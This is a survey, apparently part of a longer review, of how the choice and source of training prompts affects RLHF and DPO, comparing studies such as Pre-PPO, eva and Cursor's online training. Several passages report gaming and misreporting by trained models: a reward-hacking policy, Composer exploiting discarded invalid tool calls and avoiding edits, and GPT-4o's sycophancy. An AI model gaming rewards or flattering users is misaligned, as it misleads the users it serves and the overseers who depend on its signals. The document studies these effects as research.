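Hou and colleagues found that adding prompts improved a reward model more than adding responses to each prompt. They had 11,000 mathematics questions, with up to 40 solutions to each, and compared training sets of equal size. For example, an eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each gives as many examples as all the questions with five each. The sets with more questions produced reward models that were better at picking the best of several new answers. They therefore recommend training the reward model on as many and as varied prompts as possible, and the policy on a moderate number of good ones.

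Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested quantity on a much larger scale at ByteDance. They added five million prompts to an original one million, mostly from open sources and mostly about mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. They trained a model of about 25 billion parameters with PPO on the enlarged set. It scored 37.7 overall on an internal test, the same as when trained on only the original million. On the enlarged set, its score peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

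The policy may not have seen all six million prompts. Seeing each one once in 4,000 steps would have required 1,500 new prompts per step. If the batches were smaller, enlarging the set mainly changed the mix of prompts rather than the number the policy saw.

Shen and colleagues explain the lack of gain by examining the rewards. A program checked answers to coding tasks. On most other tasks, a reward model scored the policy's response from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, another reward model picked the best of several responses from the supervised model as the reference.

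A score above 0.5 was supposed to mean that the policy's response was better than a strong reference. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that raised the score. This reward hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

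### Pre-PPO: keeping the lowest-scoring prompts

Their remedy, Pre-PPO, filters the new prompts. The researchers score the small model's responses to these prompts and adjust the scores within each kind of task, because some kinds score higher than others. They add the lowest-scoring 10%, about 500,000 prompts, to the original million and train again. To save computation, they reuse this selection for their larger model, which has about 150 billion parameters. The resulting set is static because the selection happens once, before the new run.

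Shen and colleagues also changed the order of training. They trained the policy on coding prompts alone, gradually added mathematics, and then used the full mixture. Their main results combine this order with Pre-PPO, but one experiment on the large model adds the two changes one at a time. The scores come from the harder version of the internal test.

| Training | Overall | Science and mathematics | Coding | Out-of-distribution tasks |
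|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original million prompts | 34.0 | 28.0 | 48.5 | 35.0 |
| With Pre-PPO | 35.1 | 30.8 | 49.5 | 37.9 |
| With Pre-PPO, code and mathematics first | 35.4 | 31.9 | 50.7 | 37.1 |

Pre-PPO accounts for 1.1 of the 1.4 points. The new order mostly helped with the subjects it put first. In a separate evaluation, human raters gave the combined method 67.6 and the baseline 64.4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They did not assess Pre-PPO alone.

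Adding 500,000 randomly chosen new prompts would be the obvious control. Shen and colleagues do report that keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results noticeably worse, and adding all of them brought no gain. So the choice of prompts probably mattered, and the benefit did not come simply from having more of them.

It is less clear that the benefit came from the prompts' difficulty. To see what the filter removes, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how much editing it would take to turn one into another. The filter mostly removed prompts whose responses differed greatly in creative writing and role play, but prompts whose responses were nearly alike in mathematics and logic. When the researchers put the mathematics and logic prompts back, performance improved slightly. Most of the harm from the removed prompts therefore seems to have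 come from the open-ended ones, where the reward model had no correct answer to compare responses with.

The timing fits this explanation. Pre-PPO did no better than the baseline up to step 2,000, but then the baseline levelled off while Pre-PPO kept improving until step 4,000. If the model simply learned more from low-scoring prompts, one would expect an advantage earlier in the run. Shen and colleagues also found that test scores began to fall after about 2,100 steps on tasks without a correct reference answer, improved until about step 2,800 on tasks with a reference answer, and improved throughout on tasks checked by a program.

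### Leaving out the lowest-scoring prompts

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each from the model they were about to train. They measured each prompt's difficulty by the average reward of its ten responses, with a low average meaning a hard prompt. They then trained the model with DPO, pairing the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

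One run used the hardest quarter of the prompts. Three others used random samples of the same size from the remaining three quarters, and the last column of the table shows their average. All figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
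| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The hardest prompts still improved every model, but less than the easier ones did. For Tulu, the gap was 5.3 points, larger than the variation between the three easier samples (28.2% to 30.8%). For Llama, the gap was about half a point, smaller than that variation. Some of Tulu's gap may come from length, since the easier prompts led to responses about 40% longer and the correction for length is imperfect.

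Removing the hardest 30% of prompts from the full set raised Tulu's win rate on AlpacaEval from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing 30% at random lowered it to 33.5%. Xiao and colleagues tried several cut-offs on AlpacaEval and 30% did best, so this gain is probably somewhat inflated. On Arena-Hard, a second set of difficult user requests, the gain over the full set was only 0.6 points.

The other remedies did not help. Training Tulu on prompts ordered from easy to hard gave a win rate of 33.8%, slightly below the 34.4% from the ordinary order. Choosing the preferred response to the hardest prompts from 20 samples instead of five brought no improvement. Taking the preferred response from a 70-billion-parameter model left the win rate at 34.4% when done for the hardest 20% of prompts and lowered it to 26.1% when done for the hardest 40%.

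Xiao and colleagues' comparison does not establish their inference that hard prompts exceed what a weak model has the capacity to learn. Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are the same size and share a pretrained model, but Tulu had only had supervised fine-tuning, while Llama had also had preference training. In the experiment with the larger model's responses, a pair with one response from each model differs in style as well as quality, so DPO can teach the policy to imitate the style. The trained model's responses did become about a quarter longer in the run that fell to 26.1%.

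It is also uncertain whether a low average reward means that a prompt is hard, so "low-scoring" is a safer description of these prompts than "hard". Difficulty labels from GPT-4o agreed with the ranking in more than 85% of the cases that Xiao and colleagues checked, and Tulu and Llama ranked the prompts similarly. But *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of public DPO datasets, reports that responses to prompts labelled as more difficult tend to receive higher rewards. Either pattern could arise because Bradley-Terry training does not make scores comparable between prompts.

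### Why the two results differ

Both filters sort prompts by score, but the scores measure different things. Suppose no one can write a good answer to one prompt, and both the policy's responses and the reference answer average 1 on an absolute scale. On a second prompt, the policy's responses average 4 and the reference answer scores 6. Xiao and colleagues' measure rates the first prompt as harder. A relative score like Shen and colleagues' would be 0.5 for the first prompt and, if it followed the Bradley-Terry model, about 0.12 for the second. Pre-PPO would therefore select the second prompt, where a better answer is known to exist.

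If the reference answer is close to the best attainable one, a low score relative to it means high regret, but a low absolute score does not necessarily. Both findings could then be true, because prompts with room for improvement would be useful while prompts with uniformly poor answers would not.

The training algorithm also matters. PPO samples new responses for thousands of steps, so the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Xiao and colleagues used offline DPO, in which the starting model generated all the responses before training, so the policy could not adapt them to those errors. High-scoring prompts were therefore riskier in ByteDance's PPO runs, and discarding them was more beneficial there than it would be in offline DPO.

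Fresh responses also give a policy more chances on prompts that it rarely answers well. If it succeeds 5% of the time, five responses include a success in only 23% of cases. In the other cases, DPO trains on the better of two failures and never returns to the prompt for new responses. This can't fully explain Tulu's result, because 20 responses would include a success 64% of the time, yet drawing the preferred response from 20 did not help. OPTune, which generates fresh responses for the lowest-scoring prompts, is evidence that training can concentrate on such prompts without harm, although it keeps all the other prompts in the training set.

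The two studies also trained on different proportions of low-scoring prompts. Xiao and colleagues trained a policy on low-scoring prompts alone, while Shen and colleagues added theirs to a million unselected prompts, so the low-scoring ones made up about a third of the training set.

Model size is the weakest explanation. Shen and colleagues used models three to 20 times as large as Xiao and colleagues', but Pre-PPO, combined with the new training order, produced similar gains in Shen and colleagues' small and large models (1.2 and 1.4 points on the harder test). Size also can't explain the difference between Tulu and Llama, which are the same size.

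The unreliable reward has the most direct support of these explanations, because Shen and colleagues read the responses and saw reward hacking in them. The explanation based on relative and absolute scores is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by ranking one pool of prompts both ways and training the same model on each selection, once with PPO and once with DPO.

### The spread of the scores

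The average reward also doesn't show how much the responses to a prompt differ. If five responses to one prompt each get a reward of 1, and five responses to another get 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, both prompts have an average of 1. The first prompt is saturated, but the policy could learn to give the good response to the second more often.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts by this spread. They compare pairs of responses with a reward model $r$ and compute

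$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y,\,y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses and the term in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability that $y$ is better. If half of the responses to a prompt score 2 and the other half score 0, the preference variance is about 0.073. If the two scores are 0.2 and 0, it is about 0.0012. Because the measure uses only differences between scores, it avoids comparing absolute rewards between prompts.

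Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem that DPO's gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance, computed from the preferences that the policy itself implies. This bound fails at the start of ordinary DPO training. The policy is then identical to the reference model and implies a preference of 50% for every pair, so the variance and the bound are both zero, yet DPO learns from its first step. A second theorem covers variance measured with a separate reward model, as in the formula above, but it adds an error term that is large at the start of training, so the bound is loose there.

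The experiments are better support. Across four datasets, prompts with high variance produced better models than random prompts or prompts with low variance, on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. This also held when the selection relied on reward models with only 1 or 3 billion parameters. Using UltraFeedback's original labels, the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than the full dataset. (Guo and colleagues call these labels human, but an AI model supplied them.)

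Xiao and colleagues also used UltraFeedback. If the lowest-scoring quarter of its prompts also has little spread, that alone might explain why Tulu learned so little from those prompts. A wide spread would rule out that explanation. Selecting prompts by spread does not protect against a poor reward model. In the ByteDance study, responses to the creative-writing prompts were very different and received clearly different scores from the reward model, but learning from those differences seems to have held the policy back.

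### What happens as one policy improves

None of these comparisons shows whether the best choice of prompts changes as a model becomes stronger. Xiao and colleagues compare Tulu with Llama, which were trained differently. Hou and colleagues compare models of different sizes and find that the average gain from RLHF with a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model shrank from 4.4% at 9 billion parameters to 1.9% at 200 billion. Larger models may have less left to learn from the same prompts, but the reward model may also be poor at scoring responses from a policy six times its size.

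More recent work has the same limitation. *C2* (2026), which introduces a reward model that writes its own grading criteria, used the same 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts to train two models with DPO. Replacing a standard reasoning reward model with the new one raised the length-controlled win rate by 6 points for Tulu3 and by 2.7 for Qwen3. *C2* attributes the difference to Qwen3 having already been through more training and giving less varied responses. That would fit with saturation, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary the prompts.

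Sun and colleagues come closest to following a single policy. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model with DPO for three rounds. Its win rate over the starting model on held-out user prompts was 68.0% after the first round, 76.1% after the second and 83.0% after the third. The first round used 120,000 prompts, the second used 100,000 new ones, and the third mixed 50,000 new prompts with 50,000 from the first round. But each round also used fresh responses and a new reference model, and there was no parallel run that kept the original prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues got large gains from fresh responses to the same 1,000 prompts, so the new prompts may have contributed very little.

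Prompt diversity has been studied even less. Hou and colleagues varied the number of distinct questions for a reward model, but only in mathematics. None of these studies varied the range of topics or formats in the policy's prompts while keeping the number of prompts and their scores the same. Sun and colleagues' two prompt sets may have differed in range, but they also came from different sources.

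To test directly whether a fixed prompt set becomes less useful as a policy improves, researchers could save copies of one model at several stages of training. They would train every copy on the same candidate prompt sets, with equal numbers of prompts, responses and updates, and compare the results on prompts from outside all the sets. If the fixed set does become less useful, its disadvantage relative to newer sets should be larger for later copies.

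## Can fresh prompts be collected from people using the model?

A developer can collect fresh prompts by letting people use the model, then train on what they ask. In the full loop, the developer deploys a model, collects prompts and judgements of its responses, retrains the reward model and the policy, and deploys the new version. Each round can add new prompts, new responses to old prompts, or both, and most reports of a gain don't separate their effects.

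### From new responses to new prompts

Some versions of the loop collect new responses but not new prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the prompts came from a fixed dataset, but people labelled the policy's latest responses throughout the run, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Collecting labels during training was important for summarising text but not for simpler style tasks. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines iterative RLHF in the same way, with every round drawing its prompts from a single fixed distribution.

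Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT using new prompts from customers, collected through the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for trying out its models. Contractors, not customers, judged the responses. The researchers could in principle have collected new comparisons for each new policy, but most comparisons used responses from supervised models, with some from PPO models.

The customers' prompts differed a lot from those in public datasets. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions. Against OpenAI's own supervised model, the FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons and the T0 version 27%. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The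 example answers also differed, and the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the result is better evidence for training on prompts like those in the test than for collecting prompts from real users.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, saw two responses and chose one. For about five weeks, the researchers replaced the models roughly weekly and collected 22,000 new comparisons. Both the prompts and the responses were new, but the people using the models were paid workers, not members of the public.

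To measure the gain, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons collected using the original model. They trained another on the same number, drawn in equal parts from the original model, a version that picked the best of several responses, and the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data can't explain this because it was the same for both, but the newer comparisons had better responses as well as newer prompts, and the workers had probably improved too. The researchers could have separated these causes by having the later models answer the original prompts.

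Meta followed a similar weekly routine for *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model, producing more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta used no data from its own users. It trained five RLHF versions, and the latest beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Human raters saw almost no difference: Llama 2 won 36% of their comparisons and tied 31.5%. The later versions also had better reward models and a changed training method, so the progress can't be credited to new prompts.

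Using only the newest data can make a model worse at some tasks. Meta trained the third version of its model only on responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier rounds largely solved the problem.

### Training on live use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs the loop in hours. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and, as Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports, handles over 400 million requests a day. The prompt is the current state of the code, and the judgement is whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

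$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the policy does best by showing nothing when $p$ is below 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes over the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. In that case, the model improved mainly by making fewer suggestions that people would have rejected.

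In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a coding model that uses tools, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new checkpoint if tests show no significant decline. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

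| | Source of prompts | Source of judgements | New in each round | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 study | Fixed dataset | Paid labellers | Responses | Part of one training run |
| InstructGPT | Mostly customers | Paid contractors | Prompts and responses, with few later rounds | No fixed schedule |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Paid crowdworkers | The same workers | Prompts and responses | About a week |
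| Llama 2 | Paid annotators | The same annotators | Prompts and responses | A week |
| Cursor Tab | Users | The same users | Prompts and responses | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Users | The same users | Prompts and responses | About 5 hours |

Cursor keeps its rounds this short mainly to train on responses from the current policy, or one very close to it. For Composer, using live interactions also avoids the errors of a simulated user. Neither report compares live prompts with a fixed set of prompts whose responses are equally fresh.

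The evidence for general chat is less direct. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the win rate of a series of production chat models against GPT-4o, as judged by people, rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. All of these versions preceded the full launch in July 2024, so the rise doesn't measure the value of prompts from the public. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on real users' conversations, but the data were fixed. The paper predicts major further gains from continually updating a model but doesn't test this.

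Chat also has no equivalent of accepting an edit, so developers have to infer the user's judgement from their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried this with two public collections of conversations. Using the content of users' feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Many follow-ups change the subject. In the examples of such messages in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the paper's method makes almost no update.

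### Failures that disappear from the logs

People stop asking for what a model does badly. Suppose users begin with 1,000 requests of type A and 1,000 of type B, and the model, which never changes, succeeds on 90% of A and 30% of B. Users whose requests succeed bring similar ones the next month, while half of those whose requests fail give up on that type of request.

| Month | Requests of type A | Requests of type B | Share of type B | Overall failure rate |
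|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 950 | 650 | 41% | 34% |
| 3 | 903 | 423 | 32% | 29% |
| 5 | 815 | 179 | 18% | 21% |

By the fifth month the failure rate has nearly halved, although the model has not improved. The latest prompts match the deployment distribution exactly, so if the developer trains on them, comparing the training prompts with the logs would reveal no coverage gap. But users may still want help with B as often as with A. In the earlier toy model with one shared parameter, training on the fifth month's mix gives $\theta = 0.82$. If people would use A and B equally once both worked, the mean loss would be 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a model trained on an even mix.

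The dropout rate in this example is invented. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, which rarely received plain instructions, supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Dissatisfied users may also have the opposite effect, adding failures to the logs by rephrasing a request and trying again at once. Prompts written for one model can still be useful for judging another. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the preferences were much the same.

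Developers can counter the effect by asking people what they want before they have tried the model. For example, OpenAI's contractors wrote prompts to match the uses that applicants for its API had described. Developers can also keep older prompts, or give each type of request a fixed share of the training set, although a fixed share works only for types they already know about.

Developers can also filter out failures. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. The policy then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

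Tab runs on every user action, so users can't easily steer difficult prompts away from it. But it has a related weakness. When the model shows no suggestion, users have nothing to accept or reject, so the developer doesn't learn whether a suggestion would have been useful.

### Heavy users and missing users

A few people can supply most of the prompts. Suppose 100 customers send 10,000 prompts each and 9,900 customers send 20 each. The heavy users are 1% of customers and write 83% of the prompts. If the developer keeps at most 200 prompts per customer, the heavy users' share falls to 9%.

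Ouyang and colleagues used a cap of about this size and removed prompts that shared a long opening passage, since these are often one template filled in many times. They also put each customer's prompts entirely in the training set or entirely in a test set. Otherwise a model could score well by learning the habits of customers who appeared in both.

Capping makes the training set less like the deployment distribution because it gives weight to people instead of requests. That is reasonable for serving many kinds of user, but a developer who wants the highest average quality per request might prefer a looser cap. A few people can also supply most of the data when prompt writers are hired. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data.

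A cap cannot add prompts from people who don't use the model. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the customer group towards those employees' networks. To include other people's prompts, a developer has to recruit those people or get prompts from another source.

### Consent and privacy

A developer is allowed to keep only some of the prompts that users write. Ouyang and colleagues used Playground prompts because consent was easier to obtain there. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model, they saw a notice that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. The researchers left out prompts from customers' finished products and removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information.

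These rules protect people but can leave some kinds of prompts out of the data. Someone experimenting in the Playground may write prompts very different from those of a product that sends the model thousands of customer emails. Removing personal details may also remove requests that depend on them, such as one for help with a medical letter.

OpenAI's use of the waitlist applications suggests a partial solution. To keep the applicants anonymous, one contractor turned their descriptions into vague, general tasks, and others wrote prompts from those. A developer could do the same with private conversations if users agreed to let someone read them for this purpose. The new prompts would cover the subjects users ask about, but they might lack the mistakes, missing context and odd formatting of real prompts.

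### Rare and dangerous situations

Rare situations come up on very large services, but a random sample of users is likely to miss them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in a million met a particular dangerous situation each week, there would be 500 cases. A random sample of 100,000 users would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Developers can search the logs for such cases, but they will mainly find the dangers they thought to look for.

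Developers usually collect these prompts on purpose. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses, which supplied 42,000 comparisons in their original data. The 22,000 comparisons from the weekly rounds included none of this kind, so those rounds renewed only the helpfulness data. Meta likewise told its safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts.

Deliberate collection can distort the data too. Bai and colleagues had these workers choose the more harmful of two responses to explore how far a model would go. The conversations became more harmful at each turn, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request later in a conversation. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which the researchers attributed to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They advise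 others to have workers choose the better response most of the time.

### When users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, so they probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.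 OpenAI did not report results for the same update without the new reward, so it is uncertain how much of the change the ratings caused.

OpenAI released the model because of a separate failure in its testing, as none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over such concerns even when A/B results are good.

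OpenAI did not blame old training prompts in either part of this account, but it did say that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Fresh prompts can reveal such a change. The accompanying ratings may be a poor guide to how the model should answer, though, because a person who wants encouragement to quit a job may approve of a response that gives it.

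Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go undetected in live training because real users notice when a model fails at its task. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but not for faults that users like. Even in coding, Cursor caught one of Composer's hacks through monitoring. The policy had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

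Developers can also take prompts from live use and pay contractors to judge the responses instead of relying on users' approval, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This is slower and more expensive, and contractors have to guess what the user wanted from the prompt alone. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to skip prompts when the task was very unclear, which removed another group of real requests from the training data.

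## Can a model write its own training prompts?

Prompts written by a language model have improved a policy about as much as new prompts from an existing dataset, though few experiments compare the two. Generating them requires no users, but they may not resemble what users ask. If a model also grades the answers, its mistakes can enter the training data.

### From Self-Instruct to eva

Self-Instruct (2022) has a language model write variations on a set of seed prompts, each independently of the others. Evol-Instruct, introduced with the WizardLM models in 2023, rewrites a prompt several times in sequence, for example by adding a constraint or a reasoning step. Its developers used the results for supervised fine-tuning. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a model judge its own responses in preference training. The model also generated new prompts by varying existing ones uniformly,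 regardless of how useful each was to the policy.

In eva, the policy's rewards determine which prompts a model rewrites. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the eva work, describes the method as a game between a creator, which selects and writes prompts, and a solver, which is the policy.

### The objective behind eva

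The solver has the ordinary RLHF objective, except that its prompts come from the creator instead of a fixed distribution $D$. The creator has an objective of its own:

$$\phi^* \in \arg\max_{\phi}\; R\big(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\mathrm{true}};\, D, \theta^*(\phi)\big)$$

$$\theta^*(\phi) \in \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

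Here $\phi$ is the creator's parameters, $\pi_\phi$ is the distribution of prompts it produces, $\pi_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the deployment distribution and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the reference model. The function $R$ measures how well the prompts prepare the solver for deployment. If the creator shared the solver's reward, it could maximize that reward by writing trivial prompts that always score highly.

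Since nobody knows $\pi_{\mathrm{true}}$ in advance, Ye and colleagues replace $R$ with the solver's regret, the gap between the best policy's reward and the solver's reward on the creator's prompts. The creator's objective is to increase this regret, and the solver's is to reduce it. Under mild assumptions, if they reached an equilibrium, the solver's policy would satisfy the minimax regret rule, at least locally.

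Regret depends on the best policy, which is also unknown. The offline version of eva therefore estimates regret from a handful of the solver's own responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(x) = \max_i r(x, y_i) - \min_i r(x, y_i)$$

The online version subtracts the average reward instead of the lowest. In both versions, prompts with a larger estimate are more likely to be chosen for rewriting.

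The theoretical guarantee does not cover the algorithm that Ye and colleagues ran. They never train the creator, because maximising regret directly could make training unstable. Instead, a model rewrites the chosen prompts according to fixed instructions. Ye and colleagues list this as a weakness, because the rewriting does not use the rewards or information about what was wrong with the responses.

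### One pass of eva on three prompts

Suppose the policy writes four responses to each of three prompts, and the reward model gives them the invented scores below.

| Prompt | Rewards | Best minus worst | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 8, 8, 8, 7 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Plan a week of vegetarian meals for someone with diabetes | 9, 6, 4, 3 | 6 | 75% |
| Predict next week's lottery numbers | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 12.5% |

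The gaps add up to 8, so each draw has a 6 in 8 chance of picking the meal plan. The other two prompts get low weights because the policy has nearly mastered the first and cannot answer the third. If the program draws the meal plan, the rewriting model might add a weekly budget or a request to explain how each dinner affects blood sugar. The policy then answers the new prompts, and DPO trains it on the best and worst response to each.

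In the offline experiments, the policy wrote six responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The program then sampled a quarter of the prompts, weighting each by its gap, and a model rewrote each sampled prompt four times. The next training set was 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals.

Ye and colleagues also justify the gap by its effect on DPO. For the best policy, the quantity inside the logistic function in DPO's loss equals the difference in reward between the two responses. The loss on a pair starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69. It can fall to 0.31 when the gap is 1 and to 0.002 when the gap is 6. Training can remove almost all of the loss on the meal-plan pair, but only about half on the others. This argument assumes the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale.

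The estimate is too low when all the sampled responses are poor but a good one exists. If the policy scores 2 every time and a stronger model would score 9, the true regret is about 7 but the estimate is zero. The prompt is then unlikely to be chosen, although the policy may need help with prompts of that kind. Noise in the reward model can make the estimate too high by giving equally good responses very different scores.

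A rewrite can also turn a useful prompt into an impossible one, for example by setting the food budget at one pound a week. The offline algorithm adds rewritten prompts to the training set without first testing whether the policy's responses to them differ in quality. It is unlikely to choose the impossible prompt in the next round, but the policy has already trained on it. Ye and colleagues review earlier reinforcement learning methods that tested generated environments first and kept only those with high estimated regret.

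### Rewritten prompts compared with new human prompts

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, for one round on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For the second round, they used either eva's prompts or 10,000 unused UltraFeedback prompts, most of them written by people. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard for DPO and three related methods. The model's win rate before either round was 41.3%. The default reward model was the ready-made ArmoRM-8B. SPPO needs a reward model that compares responses in pairs, so its runs used the much smaller PairRM-0.4B.

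| Method | After round 1 | Round 2, new human prompts | Round 2, eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 57.2% | 60.3% |

The headline DPO result is a rise from 51.6% to 60.1%, but new human prompts gave nearly the same rise, so most of the 8.5-point gain cannot be credited specifically to generated prompts. Eva outperformed new human prompts with all four methods, by 6.1 points with SimPO and 0.3 with DPO.

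On AlpacaEval 2.0, the second round made little difference. The length-controlled win rate for DPO was 55.0% after the first round, 55.4% with eva and 55.7% with new human prompts. Eva outperformed new human prompts by 1.5 points with SimPO and by less than half a point with the other two methods.

The comparison also gave eva an advantage unrelated to who wrote the prompts. Eva selected its seed prompts by reward gap, while the new human prompts were an unselected sample. A fair comparison would have required applying the same selection to the unused part of UltraFeedback.

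The evidence has other limits. Ye and colleagues used a single random seed, and Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, so chance alone can move a win rate by about two points. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 judged the responses on both benchmarks, and a reward model chose the training responses, so no person checked whether the responses had improved. The policy and the benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger models might gain either more or less from rewritten UltraFeedback prompts.

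It is also uncertain whether Gemma wrote its own prompts, because the settings list both Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, as rewriters and do not specify which produced the main results. If Gemini did, the experiment shows that a stronger model can write useful prompts for a weaker one.

### Further rounds and larger prompt sets

The gains became smaller as Ye and colleagues repeated the process. With 10,000 prompts per round, eva raised the DPO model's Arena-Hard win rate to 60.1% in the second round, 62.0% in the third and 62.2% in the fourth. With new human prompts instead, the model reached 61.2% by the third round.

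With 20,000 prompts per round, new human prompts lowered the win rate from 53.2% after the first round to 47.0% after the second, while eva raised it to 59.5%. It is odd that more human prompts hurt when 10,000 had helped so much. Length may explain some of the gap between the two methods, because the eva model's responses were 37% longer than those of the model trained on new human prompts, and these win rates are not corrected for length.

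In another run, eva improved a model that had already trained for one round on all of UltraFeedback, about 60,000 prompts. The model scored 58.9% after that round, 59.6% after one round of eva and 61.9% after a second. In the experiments with smaller sets, training longer on the same prompts did not match eva's results.

The online version of Eva generates prompts during the run. At first, training uses only original prompts while a store of rewritten ones fills up. Each batch then takes half its prompts from the store until the originals run out, after which all prompts come from the store. With the reinforcement learning method RLOO, training on 10,000 human prompts gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 52.6%. Eva started from the same 10,000 and reached 57.3%, 60.5% and 62.4% after training on 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts in total.

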